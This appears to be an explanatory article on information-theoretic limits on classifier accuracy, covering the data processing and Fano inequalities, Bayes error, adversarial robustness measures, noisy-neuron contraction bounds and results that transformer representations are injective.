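# Information-theoretic bounds on neural network accuracy and adversarial robustness

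## Information, layers and adversarial perturbations

Information-theoretic bounds on neural networks are limits on accuracy set by how much information a network's input, or the output of one of its layers, contains about the correct answer. The networks discussed here are classifiers, functions fitted to labelled examples that take an input such as a photograph and return a label such as "cat". If a photograph is too blurred to show whether an animal is a cat or a dog, no network can classify it reliably. Later layers also cannot recover the distinguishing details once an early layer has discarded them. Information theory, the mathematics of communication that Claude Shannon founded in 1948, makes both limits precise.

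Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to stay correct when someone slightly alters the input to cause a mistake. Networks that label ordinary images almost perfectly often fail under alterations too small for a person to notice. Researchers disagree about whether these failures happen because the networks discard information, and whether any classifier could avoid them on the same data.

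Y is the true label, X is the input, T is the output of a hidden layer, and Ŷ is the network's prediction. A hidden layer is a layer between the input and the output, and its output is also called a "representation". All four symbols are random variables because the labelled example is drawn at random.

### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty about Y before anyone looks at the input:

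H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a label with ten equally likely values has log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits.

Conditional entropy, H(Y|X), is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. Suppose Y is a fair bit and X is a copy of it that noise flips with probability 0.1. Given X, Y has the same value with probability 0.9, so H(Y|X) is the entropy of a 90/10 split, which is 0.469 bits.

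Mutual information is the difference between the two, the average number of bits by which seeing X reduces uncertainty about Y:

I(Y;X) = H(Y) − H(Y|X).

For the noisy copy, it is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. Natural logarithms give the same quantities in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

Reversibly recoding X or Y does not change the mutual information between them. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, rely on this property to compare layers whose individual neurons encode quite different features. They also point out a drawback, which is that mutual information does not reflect how complicated the relation between X and Y is. For example, an image whose pixels have been shuffled by a fixed rule carries exactly as many bits about its label as the original, although a person could no longer read it.

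### Layers as a chain

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write a typical network as a composition of functions. The first layer acts on the input X, each later layer acts on the output of the layer before it, and a final softmax step turns the last scores into probabilities for the labels. Each layer combines its inputs using a matrix of weights and a simple nonlinear function. The computation uses nothing else, so X determines a layer's output T, whatever the true label Y is.

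In probabilities, p(t|x,y) = p(t|x), and the variables form what mathematicians call a Markov chain:

Y → X → T → Ŷ.

The arrows mean that each variable depends on the earlier ones only through its immediate predecessor, not that one causes the next. In *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice*, Turgeman and Tirer (2025) apply the same argument to any processing of an input, such as removing noise from a photograph before classifying it.

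The chain holds even though training uses labels, because those labels belong to other examples and the weights no longer change when a new input arrives. It also holds for architectures with skip connections, which carry the output of an early layer past the layers that follow, as long as T includes everything that travels forward at that depth. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby likewise treat a whole layer, however many neurons it has, as one random variable.

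### The data processing inequality

If T depends on X alone, then

I(Y;T) ≤ I(Y;X).

This is the data processing inequality. Its proof needs only the chain rule for mutual information, which Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, list among the standard results of the field. What a pair of variables reveals about Y equals what the first reveals, plus what the second adds once the first is known. The pair (X, T) allows two orders:

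I(Y;X,T) = I(Y;X) + I(Y;T|X)

I(Y;X,T) = I(Y;T) + I(Y;X|T)

The term I(Y;T|X) is zero, because T adds nothing about Y for someone who already has X. Equating the two lines gives

I(Y;X) = I(Y;T) + I(Y;X|T).

The last term cannot be negative, so the inequality follows. That term is also the exact loss at the layer, the number of bits about Y that X could still add once T is known. The proof also holds when T involves random draws, as when a network adds noise to a layer, provided the draws are independent of Y given X.

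Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby apply the data processing inequality layer by layer, which gives a sequence that never increases from I(Y;X) through each hidden layer to I(Y;Ŷ). A layer T satisfies I(Y;T) = I(Y;X) exactly when I(Y;X|T) = 0. T is then a sufficient statistic for Y, meaning that it keeps all the information the image contains about the label, though it may discard much else about the image.

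### Bayes error and the nine-copies example

Fano's inequality converts the uncertainty that remains about Y, measured in bits, into a lower bound on the error rate of any guess. A more direct quantity is the Bayes error, the lowest error rate that any classifier can reach on a given distribution of inputs and labels. The classifier that attains it picks the most probable label for each input, so the Bayes error is one minus the average, over inputs, of the largest p(y|x).

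Turgeman and Tirer work with a case where the Bayes error, the error rate of the best possible classifier, has an explicit formula. Two equally likely classes each form a round Gaussian cloud with the same spread. The Bayes error is 15.9% if the centres lie two standard deviations apart and 2.3% if they lie four apart. For photographs, nobody knows the true distribution, so the Bayes error can only be estimated.

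Turgeman and Tirer also prove, for two classes, a counterpart of the data processing inequality for error. If T is a processed version of the data X, the best classifier that reads T errs at least as often as the best one that reads X, because any rule that reads T can be applied to X by computing T first.

All of this can be computed by hand for a small artificial problem. The label Y is a fair bit. The input X is nine copies of Y, and noise flips each copy independently with probability 0.1. The copies are equally reliable, so the best rule is a majority vote, which fails only when noise flips five or more of them. This happens about 0.09% of the time, which is the Bayes error. The nine copies together carry 0.995 bits of information about Y, while a single copy carries 0.531 bits. The best guess from one copy is wrong 10% of the time, so a network whose first layer passes on only one copy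 errs at least that often, however good its later layers are.

Even here, a statistic can allow optimal accuracy without being sufficient. The number of ones among the nine copies is a sufficient statistic, because their order is irrelevant to Y. Keeping only the majority value loses information about Y, because it discards the margin of the vote. A five-to-four split gives odds of nine to one in favor of the majority value, while a unanimous vote gives odds of about 387 million to one. The majority value therefore carries 0.990 bits about Y, compared with 0.995 for the full input, but predicting Y from it still gives the lowest possible error rate.

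### Adversarial examples and budgets

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For a given image and a chosen wrong label, they searched for the smallest change that made the network output that label. In every network they studied, they found a hard-to-see change for every image they tried. On handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 brought a network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable but left accuracy at 51%, so the direction of a change matters far more than its size.

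The perturbation is usually written δ, and the perturbed input X̃ = X + δ. The network receives only X̃, not δ separately, which is one of several things people may mean when they say the network cannot see a perturbation. The budget ε is the largest size δ may have. Carlini and Wagner describe the common measures of that size. The ℓ0 measure is the number of pixels changed (in the nine-copies example, the number of copies the adversary flips). The ℓ2 measure is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared changes. The ℓ∞ measure is the largest change to any single value, so an ℓ∞ budget lets the adversary change every pixel by up to ε.

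The same changes rank quite differently depending on the measure. The table shows this for a 32 by 32 pixel colour image, which has 3,072 values between 0 and 1.

| Change | ℓ0 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One value in one pixel, from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One value in each of 100 pixels, by 25/255 | 100 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| Every value in the image, by 8/255 | 1,024 | 1.74 | 0.03 |

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 defended networks under the perturbation budgets that most of the field uses. These are 8/255 in ℓ∞ or 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, which has 32-by-32 images in ten classes, and 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet, which has larger photographs in a thousand classes.

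A budget is meant to keep the change small enough that the true label stays the same. Carlini and Wagner treat the measures as reasonable approximations of how different two images look to a person, though none is perfect. A budget can be too large to make sense. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out that an adversary who may move each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform gray.

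### Attacks that follow the gradient

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its loss, a number that is large when the network gives the true label a low probability. An attacker can hold the weights fixed and adjust the input to increase the loss instead. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input shows, for each pixel, which direction does so. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into an attack with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

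δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ loss).

The method changes every pixel by the full budget ε, increasing or decreasing it according to the sign of the gradient. With ε = 0.25 on handwritten digits, it raised one network's error rate to 89.4%.

Goodfellow and colleagues attribute its success to the nearly linear behaviour of networks. Suppose a weighted sum covers 3,072 pixel values and every weight has magnitude 0.1. If each value moves by 8/255 in the direction that matches its weight's sign, the sum shifts by about 9.6. If the directions are random, most of the contributions cancel and the sum typically shifts by about 0.17. The gap widens with more pixels, because the first shift grows in proportion to their number and the second only with its square root. This would also explain why the random noise that Szegedy and colleagues tried was harmless.

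Mądry and colleagues take many small steps instead of one. After each step they recompute the gradient, and if the perturbation has left the allowed set, they move it back to the nearest allowed point. They then train the network on the resulting images. In this adversarial training, they seek weights that minimise the worst loss any allowed δ can cause, averaged over examples. Their CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. At a budget of 8/255 in ℓ∞, its accuracy was 56.1% against the one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps and 45.8% against twenty.

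### Clean, robust and certified accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed inputs that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Nobody can try every perturbation, and a network that withstands one attack on an image may still fail under another, so a tested figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy. The falling scores of Mądry's network show how far a weak attack can overstate robust accuracy.

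Mądry and colleagues mention a worse case, a defence with a reported accuracy of 70% at a per-pixel budget of 0.7, which is enough to turn every image gray and reduce any classifier to guessing. The defence had been tested only against a one-step attack. Another defence, defensive distillation, had cut the success rate of known attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded on every image. *RobustBench* (2020) therefore scores all networks with AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of attacks, and also invites stronger attacks designed for a particular defence. Under AutoAttack, the most robust CIFAR-10 network in Bunzel's comparison has a robust accuracy of 75.28% at a budget of 8/255. Its clean accuracy is 93.6%, compared with 99.5% for the best network without adversarial training.

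Certified accuracy is a lower bound on the same quantity. It counts only correctly classified inputs for which someone has proved that no perturbation within the budget changes the answer. The proof is simple for a linear classifier, because an input is safe from every change shorter than its distance to the boundary between the classes. Deep networks need more complicated proofs, which often fail to certify inputs that are safe. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, replaced a network's answer with its most frequent answer over many noisy versions of the input, and derived a safe radius from how often that answer occurs. On ImageNet they certified 49% of images at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, with a clean accuracy of 67%. Because they estimated the frequency by sampling, each certificate had at most a 0.1% chance of error.

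Certified accuracies are still well below tested ones. *LipNeXt* (2026) compares recent certified networks on CIFAR-10. At its largest ℓ2 budget, 108/255 (about 0.42), an older network called AOL scores highest, with 49.0% certified and 71.6% clean accuracy. The twenty networks that Bunzel lists for the slightly larger ℓ2 budget of 0.5 average 76.4% under AutoAttack. Because these are different networks, the gap cannot be attributed to weak proofs alone. Some of it may come from perturbations that AutoAttack misses, and some from accuracy lost in designing a network so that its robustness can be proved.

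## The case that hidden-layer information limits accuracy

A label with 1,000 equally likely values takes 9.97 bits to specify. If one layer of a network passes on only 5 bits about that label, the later layers cannot recover the rest, however large they are or however long they are trained. The argument is strong because it assumes nothing about the architecture, the training method or the kind of data. It still needs a way to convert the number of missing bits into an error rate.

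### Fano's inequality

Robert Fano's 1961 textbook on information theory contains the standard conversion. Let K be the number of possible labels and Pe the network's error rate. Someone who sees only the prediction Ŷ has H(Y|Ŷ) bits of uncertainty about the label, and can resolve it in two stages. The first is to find out whether the prediction is right. This takes at most h(Pe) bits, where h(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability p. If the prediction is right, nothing remains to be learned. If it is wrong, which happens a fraction Pe of the time, K − 1 labels remain, and picking out the true one takes at most log₂(K − 1) bits. Adding the two stages gives Fano's inequality:

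H(Y|Ŷ) ≤ h(Pe) + Pe log₂(K − 1).

For any network that does at least as well as random guessing, the right side increases with Pe, so a large remaining uncertainty implies a high error rate.

The data processing inequality brings in the hidden layers. Since the network computes Ŷ from T, the prediction has at most I(Y;T) bits about the label, and therefore

h(Pe) + Pe log₂(K − 1) ≥ H(Y) − I(Y;T).

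This holds for every layer, so the layer with the least information about Y bounds the accuracy of the whole network. When each layer receives input only from the one before it, that is always the last hidden layer, though much of the information may have been lost in far earlier layers.

If one layer carries 5 bits of information about which of 1,000 equally likely classes an input belongs to, 4.97 bits of uncertainty remain. By Fano's inequality, the error rate is then at least 40.1%, so accuracy is at most 59.9%. The upper bound on accuracy is about 29% with 2 bits and about 94% with 9 bits.

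Many authors use a simpler and weaker form, which replaces h(Pe) by its maximum of 1 bit and K − 1 by K:

Pe ≥ (H(Y|T) − 1) / log₂ K.

In the example, the bound gives nearly the same answer, an error of at least 39.8%. *Rethinking Fano's Inequality in Ensemble Learning* (Morishita, Morio and colleagues, 2022) points out that the bound is uninformative for two classes. The uncertainty about a binary label never exceeds 1 bit, so the bound is never above zero.

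Fano's inequality also gives the minimum information a network must have to reach a known accuracy. *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* (2025) applies it to a network with 80% accuracy on ten classes of unequal size, whose predictions must carry at least 1.3262 nats about the label. The predictions shared an estimated 1.9 nats with the input, which is consistent with that minimum. Predictions cannot share more information with the label than with the input, so these could carry at most about 1.9 nats about the label. That limit would allow an accuracy of about 94%, so it does not explain 14 points of the network's error.

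### The same limit in terms of Bayes error

Turgeman and Tirer proved for two classes that the Bayes error computed from T is never below the Bayes error computed from X. The same holds for any number of classes and for layers that add random noise, and the proof needs no count of bits. Because T depends on X alone, p(y|t) is an average over the inputs x that could have produced t:

p(y|t) = Σₓ p(x|t) p(y|x).

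A classifier that reads T must give all these inputs the same answer. A classifier that reads X can choose the best label for each of them separately, so it does at least as well:

max_y Σₓ p(x|t) p(y|x) ≤ Σₓ p(x|t) max_y p(y|x).

Averaging both sides over t gives the best accuracy from T on the left and the best accuracy from X on the right, which completes the proof.

The proof also shows that a layer raises the Bayes error only if it gives the same output to inputs that don't share a most probable label. A layer can therefore discard a great deal of information without raising the error. The majority vote in the nine-copies example merges only inputs with the same most probable label, so it leaves the error unchanged.

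### How loose Fano's inequality can be

Layers with the same number of bits can differ enormously in usefulness. Suppose a layer reports only which of 32 nearly equal groups the label belongs to. That is 5 bits about the 1,000 classes, but some 31 labels remain equally likely and the best guess is right 3.2% of the time. Now suppose the layer names a single label, which is right 59.9% of the time, and its errors fall evenly on the other 999. That is also 5 bits, and it reaches Fano's ceiling exactly. Knowing only that a layer carries 5 bits thus places the best possible accuracy somewhere between 3.2% and 59.9%. (It cannot be lower, because the best guess is right with probability at least 2 to the power −H(Y|T).)

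*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib et al., 2026) splits the slack in Fano's inequality into two terms when labels are equally likely. The first is zero only if every predicted label is wrong equally often, and the second only if all the wrong labels are equally likely after an error. In the example with 32 groups, the second term accounts for nearly all the slack. An accuracy of 3.2% implies only 0.12 bits under Fano's inequality, although 5 are present. Real classifiers confuse huskies with wolves far more often than with teapots, so the second term is seldom small.

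A model can also be less accurate than the information in a layer allows, because later layers may not use what they receive. Karim and colleagues gave language models a value early in a prompt and asked for it later. In one setting, they examined the trials in which Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, named the wrong value. A linear classifier reading the model's last layer still recovered the right value 74% of the time, against about 2% by chance. The information in that layer therefore allowed much higher accuracy than the model achieved.

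Morishita and colleagues show that counting this unused information makes the bounds more informative. They studied ensembles, in which several networks each make a prediction and a rule such as a vote combines the predictions. If five networks answer 0, 1, 1, 0 and 1, the vote gives 1 even if the most reliable of the five said 0. They built 16 kinds of ensemble from language models and tested them on standard language tasks. Their bound, which subtracts the information lost in combining answers, predicted which ensembles did better, while an older bound that ignored this loss did not.

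In the nine-copies example, both kinds of bound can be calculated exactly. The table shows what happens when a layer keeps only some of the nine noisy copies of Y.

| Copies kept | Uncertainty left (bits) | Fano's error floor | Bayes error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.469 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 0.138 | 1.9% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 0.043 | 0.47% | 0.86% |
| 9 | 0.0046 | 0.036% | 0.089% |

With one copy, Fano's floor equals the Bayes error, because the guess is equally unreliable whichever value the copy has. With all nine copies, the floor is less than half the Bayes error. Five-to-four splits make up only 0.8% of the inputs but account for 84% of the uncertainty and 93% of the errors, and averaging the uncertainty over all inputs obscures this. Applying Fano's inequality to each input separately and then averaging the resulting error rates gives the true Bayes error of 0.089%, and this method is always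 exact with two classes.

### Ceilings for emotion labels

*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) compares the two kinds of bound on GoEmotions, a collection of about 58,000 short texts that people labelled with 27 emotions or "neutral". The annotators often disagreed, so if the true label is the answer of an annotator picked at random, no classifier can be right every time.

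For tasks with several classes, Inoshita uses the Bayes error as the main limit on accuracy, because even a Fano bound computed for each text is generally looser. When the task is split into 28 yes-or-no questions, one for each label, the two bounds coincide. The lowest possible error then averages 3.7%, ranging from 0.3% for grief to 21.8% for neutral.

The Bayes error is hard to estimate here because each text has only 3.4 annotators on average, and three people may agree on a text that a hundred would disagree about. With the emotions grouped into seven classes, the raw shares of annotators give a Bayes error of 25.8%, while an estimator designed for small samples gives 39.1%. A widely used classifier errs 38.8% of the time, so it could improve by 13 points if the first estimate is right, but not at all if the second is. Some of the disagreement also comes from carelessness, which would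 make the task look harder than it is. After allowing for this, Inoshita firmly claims only that at least about 33% of the classifier's error is irreducible.

A larger network, ModernBERT-large, did not do meaningfully better, with an error of 38.6%. This is consistent with a limit in the data but does not prove one. The limit here also comes from the text and the people who labelled it, and hidden layers can only make it stricter.

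### Inputs and memories that lack the answer

The bounds are most convincing when someone can prove that information is missing instead of estimating it. Thapa and Hernández (2026), in *Identifiability of Relational Queries in Multi-View Pretraining*, describe a company whose billing system identifies customers by email address and whose support system uses a customer code. Unless something links the two systems, their data don't determine whether a customer has both an overdue invoice and an urgent support ticket. Thapa and Hernández prove that, for any such question, there are two possible states of the company's data that look identical through the shared records but give opposite answers. Any method errs at least half the time on one of the two, however large the model and however many records it sees. Adding a table that links addresses to codes removes the limit.

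A memory of fixed size produces the same kind of shortage inside a network. A recurrent network reads a text piece by piece and keeps only a state of fixed size, so whatever it later recalls must fit in that state. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis*, consider a text with N independent facts of b bits each and a state of at most B bits. A question about one fact, chosen at random, arrives only after the network has read everything. The bits that the state holds about the separate facts add up to at most B, so on average it holds at most B/N bits about the fact in question. The weaker form of Fano's inequality then gives

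Pe ≥ 1 − B/(Nb) − 1/b.

If a network must store 1,000 facts of 8 bits each in a state of 4,000 bits, it has half the capacity the facts require. The formula gives an error of at least 37.5%, and the full inequality gives 38.0%. A network that stored 500 facts exactly and guessed the rest would err 49.8% of the time. Shannon's theory of lossy compression shows that encoding many facts jointly can bring the error arbitrarily close to the 38% floor, so Fano's inequality is tight here.

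Chen and colleagues tested the idea on small networks with 8-bit facts. A network with a state of 64 numbers had an error of 99.4%, about the same as guessing. When they added one attention layer, which can access every earlier part of the text, the error fell to zero. This result is consistent with the bound because the attention layer stores a record of the whole text, so its memory grows with the length of the text.

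However, the networks failed much sooner than the theorem requires. The results for states of different sizes lined up when Chen and colleagues assumed that each number held only 0.39 bits, a value they fitted to the data. At that rate, 64 numbers hold about 25 bits, or three facts, though at 16 bits per number they could in principle hold 128 facts. The experiment therefore supports the predicted shape of the decline, but most of the shortfall came from how the networks used their memory.

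Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Constrained Embodied Perception*, largely the same group, extended the bound to models that answer questions about long video-like sequences. If each of N frames has d attributes with K possible values, an agent that keeps only m bits has an error of at least

1 − (m/(Nd) + 1) / log₂ K.

A bound also applies to agents that choose which frames to keep before they know the question. An agent that keeps w of N frames is right at most w/N + (1 − w/N)/K of the time, because it must guess among K answers when the question is about a frame it dropped.

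Lin and colleagues then tested seven open models with 3 to 31 billion parameters on artificial walkthroughs, with 4,096 tokens of text and images per answer. When the system chose frames without regard to the question, the models answered 3–19% of the retrieval questions correctly. When it stored all the frames and fetched some after receiving the question, they answered 75–94% correctly. Neither larger models nor a compressed running summary made up for missing frames, and removing the summary raised the average score of the group's main model from 35.4 to 58.0.

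Some arguments of this type fail. Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA*, study questions that require a language model to connect several facts in a long text. They show that if all answers are equally likely, the answer requires β bits and the model's output can carry C bits, then accuracy is at most (C + 1)/β. They report that the accuracy of two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, declines as predicted when the questions need more steps and the texts grow longer. But they define β as the uncertainty about the answer given the question and the text. The text contains all the necessary evidence, so that uncertainty is zero and the theorem allows perfect accuracy. The predicted decline comes from a separate assumption that β grows with the length of the text and the number of steps. The models' accuracy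 does decline, but because they have difficulty using the information rather than because they lack it.

### Noise in the layers

Ordinary networks compute each layer exactly, but analog chips and biological neurons do not. John von Neumann introduced the model of a circuit built from parts that sometimes fail, as *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (2025) recounts. In such a circuit, information does not merely fail to increase from one step to the next. It shrinks by at least a fixed proportion. If a noisy step turns T into T′, a strong data processing inequality states that

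I(Y;T′) ≤ η I(Y;T), with η < 1.

*Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) defines the contraction coefficient η as the largest share of the difference between any two input distributions that can remain after the step. Because η is a maximum over all pairs of input distributions, it depends only on the noise, not on the data.

For a single bit that flips with probability ξ, the coefficient is (1 − 2ξ)², which is 0.64 at ξ = 0.1. A bit that passes through ten such steps therefore keeps at most 0.64¹⁰, or about 1%, of its information. For a fair bit, the exact amount left is 0.008 bits, and the best guess of its original value is right only 55.4% of the time.

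Such products mislead when the steps are not noisy. Karim and colleagues use such a product to explain why language models lose track of values over longer stretches of text, but the models they tested add no deliberate noise when computing their layers. When a model gave the wrong answer, the right value could often still be read from its last layer.

### How many neurons noise demands

Zhou, Zhuang and colleagues (2021), in *Information contraction in noisy binary neural networks and its implications*, extended the result from single bits to whole layers. Their general formula compares the outputs that a noisy step produces from two different inputs. If input k leads to output j with probability a(k,j), then

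η ≤ 1 − min (Σⱼ √(a(k,j) a(l,j)))²,

where the minimum is over all pairs of different inputs k and l. The sum measures how much the two sets of outputs overlap. For one neuron with ξ = 0.1, the output probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 for one input and 0.1 and 0.9 for the other. The sum is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, its square is 0.36, and the bound is again 0.64.

For a layer of n neurons that fail independently, the formula becomes

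η ≤ 1 − (4ξ − 4ξ²)ⁿ.

One can picture each neuron as losing its signal completely with probability 0.36, so a layer of n neurons loses everything only if all n do. A layer of three neurons can keep at most 95.3% of the information, and a layer of nine at most 99.99%. Over ten layers, these limits fall to 62% and 99.9%, compared with about 1% for layers of one neuron. An earlier method, by Evans and Schulman, adds the neurons' coefficients. For three neurons, this gives a limit of 1.92, or 192%, which doesn't restrict how much information the layer can keep.

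In the nine-copies example, a network can use this redundancy by having each of the nine neurons in a layer take a majority vote over the previous layer. Suppose noise then flips each result with probability 0.1. After ten layers, a final noise-free vote is wrong only 0.88% of the time, compared with 44.6% for the single bit. Redundancy helps less if the neurons tend to make errors together, and Zhou and colleagues prove a smaller upper bound on the surviving information for one such case.

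Combining the contraction with Fano's inequality gives a minimum size for the network. Suppose it has L layers, the last of which is a single output neuron, and must compute some function of its input with an error of at most δ. With a = 4ξ − 4ξ² and Δ = 1 − h(δ), the number of hidden neurons N must satisfy

N ≥ (L − 1) · log(1 − (Δ/(1 − a))^(1/(L−1))) / log a.

For ξ = 0.1 and δ = 0.2, ten hidden layers need at least 25 neurons in total, and a hundred need at least 469. The minimum average per layer rises from 2.5 to about 4.7 because a longer chain of layers needs more protection at each step.

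When neurons are noisy, every extra layer is another place to lose information. This counts against a familiar argument for deep networks, that extra layers often allow a noiseless network to compute a function with fewer neurons. Zhou and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with the parity function, which reports whether the number of ones in the input is odd. For 500 million inputs, neurons that fail 37% of the time and an allowed error of 40%, the lowest bound is about 61 neurons, at four layers, compared with about 7 neurons, at six layers, without noise. Both figures are minimums that a real network may not be able to reach, and the noise level is extreme.

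Architecture also affects the minimum number of components a receiver needs when its hardware is faulty. *Reliable Remote Inference from Unreliable Components* (Liu, Ma and Tafazolli, 2026) analyses such receivers, including those with processors exposed to radiation in orbit. A component that flips its bit with probability 0.1 can pass on at most 0.531 bits, so m components supply at most 0.531m bits about the task, and delivering 10 bits takes at least 19 components. If the receiver first decodes the signal and then works only from the decoded version, the same information must cross faulty components twice, and the minimum doubles to 38. If the second stage can also read the original signal, the lower bound returns to 19.

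## The case that the limit rarely binds

An ordinary network adds no noise to its layers, so a layer loses information only when it gives the same output to different inputs. If every input has an output of its own, the layer is injective, and anyone who knew the network and saw T could work out X. T then keeps everything the input contains about the label:

I(Y;T) = I(Y;X).

The Bayes error and Fano's lower bound on error are the same at such a layer as at the input, so the layer does not limit accuracy any further.

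Very small layers can be injective. In the nine-copies example, suppose a single neuron sums the nine copies with random real weights. The 512 possible inputs form 130,816 pairs, and two inputs collide only if the weights satisfy a particular equation, such as w₁ + w₄ = w₇. With probability one, random real weights satisfy none of these equations, so the neuron's output identifies all nine copies and keeps all 0.995 bits about Y. A later layer may not use all of this information. If the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, a layer that only checks whether the output reaches 1/2 recovers just the first copy and errs 10% of the time, while the best possible decoder of the same output errs 0.09% of the time.

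### Language models that keep the whole prompt

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that transformers, the attention-based networks behind most language models, almost surely map different prompts to different internal representations. This holds even though some steps inside a transformer look lossy. Normalisation, for example, removes the scale of a layer's values, and attention averages over many positions.

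Their theorem concerns the final layer's state at the last token of the prompt, the vector from which the model predicts the next token. It assumes a finite vocabulary, a maximum prompt length and smooth activation functions such as tanh or GELU. The initial weights must come from a continuous distribution such as a Gaussian, and training must consist of finitely many gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. Under these conditions, with probability one, no two different prompts produce the same state.

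Nikolaou and colleagues take two different prompts and treat the squared distance between their final states as a function of the weights. Every component of the model is real-analytic, meaning that a convergent power series describes it around each point. The distance function is therefore real-analytic too, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume, much as a curve has no area. They rule out the first case by constructing weights that give the two prompts different final states. If the prompts differ at the last token, these weights reduce the final state to that token's own vector plus its position. If they differ earlier, one attention head attends almost entirely to the first place where they differ. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, so random initial weights almost surely avoid all of these zero-volume sets. A gradient step could undo this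 only by mapping a region of positive volume into one of the sets, and they prove that this almost surely never happens.

The theorem also holds before training. A randomly initialised model can only guess the next token, but it keeps as much information about that token as the trained model does. The bound is therefore the same for both, even though the trained model may predict the token very well.

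Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for collisions in trained models, including GPT-2, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1. They compared the final states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and none came within their collision threshold of 10⁻⁶. The smallest distance in the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001, and distances generally grew with depth. In a harder test, they appended every token in the vocabulary to each of the ten prompts with the closest states, and found no collisions among more than 343 billion further pairs.

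The theorem does not strictly cover real computers, which store numbers with finitely many digits. The weights a computer can represent form a finite grid with no volume, so every real model could in principle be an exception. A state of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each has 65,536 bits, and a token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes about 17 bits to specify, so some prompts of more than about 3,900 tokens must collide, meaning that they share a final state. Tests suggest that such collisions are very rare among ordinary prompts. When Nikolaou and colleagues rounded the weights of three models to 4 or 8 bits, they found no collisions, and the closest final states in the 4-bit versions were at least 1.7 apart.

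They also recovered prompts from hidden states. The state at each position depends only on the text up to that point, so their algorithm tries candidate tokens one position at a time until one reproduces the observed state. It recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small, in 28 seconds on average. It also recovered 50 shorter prompts without error from 4-bit versions of two larger models. The algorithm needs the states at every position, and no one has yet found an efficient method that uses only the last state. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) similarly describes the difficulty for GPT-2 as one of computation, since exactly one text fits the hidden states. The language models that Karim and colleagues tested also held information that they failed to use.

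### Image networks

The theorem does not extend to image networks, but many of their layers also seem to be nearly injective. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a convolutional network on handwritten digits and recorded only whether each neuron's output was positive. These signs alone distinguished almost all of 10,000 images. The signs' entropy stayed close to ln 10,000, or 9.21 nats, at every measured layer throughout training. This is surprising because two of the layers use max-pooling, which keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values.

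A sample of 10,000 images cannot prove that a layer is injective on all images. Estimates of I(Y;T) from a sample are also a poor guide to accuracy. If all the sampled outputs differ, each occurs with only one label, so the estimate equals the full entropy of the labels whatever the layer computes.

Information about the image seems to disappear near the output. In *Partitioning for Intrinsic Model Inversion Resistance in Collaborative Inference*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained networks to reconstruct images from the layers of four classifiers. In a vision transformer, reconstruction was still accurate from the sixth and last layer, which carries a vector for each patch of the image alongside the one used for the decision. In networks with skip connections, greater depth sometimes made reconstruction slightly easier. Once a layer had grouped the images of each class into a cluster,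 reconstruction errors were over four times those from early layers. A poor reconstruction may reflect a weak attack as well as missing information. Even a real loss at this stage need not reduce accuracy, because the clusters still identify the class.

### Infinite mutual information

Continuous inputs cause a different problem, because a real number has infinitely many digits and a noiseless layer can pass on all of them. Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, proved that I(X;T) is then infinite at every layer for almost every choice of weights. They assume that at least part of the input's distribution has a continuous density. They also assume that the activation function is either smooth and strictly increasing, like tanh, or stretches distances only by bounded factors, like the leaky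 ReLU, which joins two straight lines of positive slope.

Amjad and Geiger begin by dividing the N-dimensional input space into cubes of side 1/m and recording only which cube contains X. As the cubes shrink, the entropy of this record grows like N log m, where the factor N is the dimension of the distribution. For technical reasons, they use a variant of entropy, −log Σ p², which is never larger than Shannon's.

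At each layer, multiplying by almost any weight matrix preserves the dimension, unless the layer has fewer neurons than the dimension. In that case, the dimension falls to the number of neurons. The activation function doesn't change it. The dimension at any layer therefore equals the smallest width up to that point, including the input's, and is at least one.

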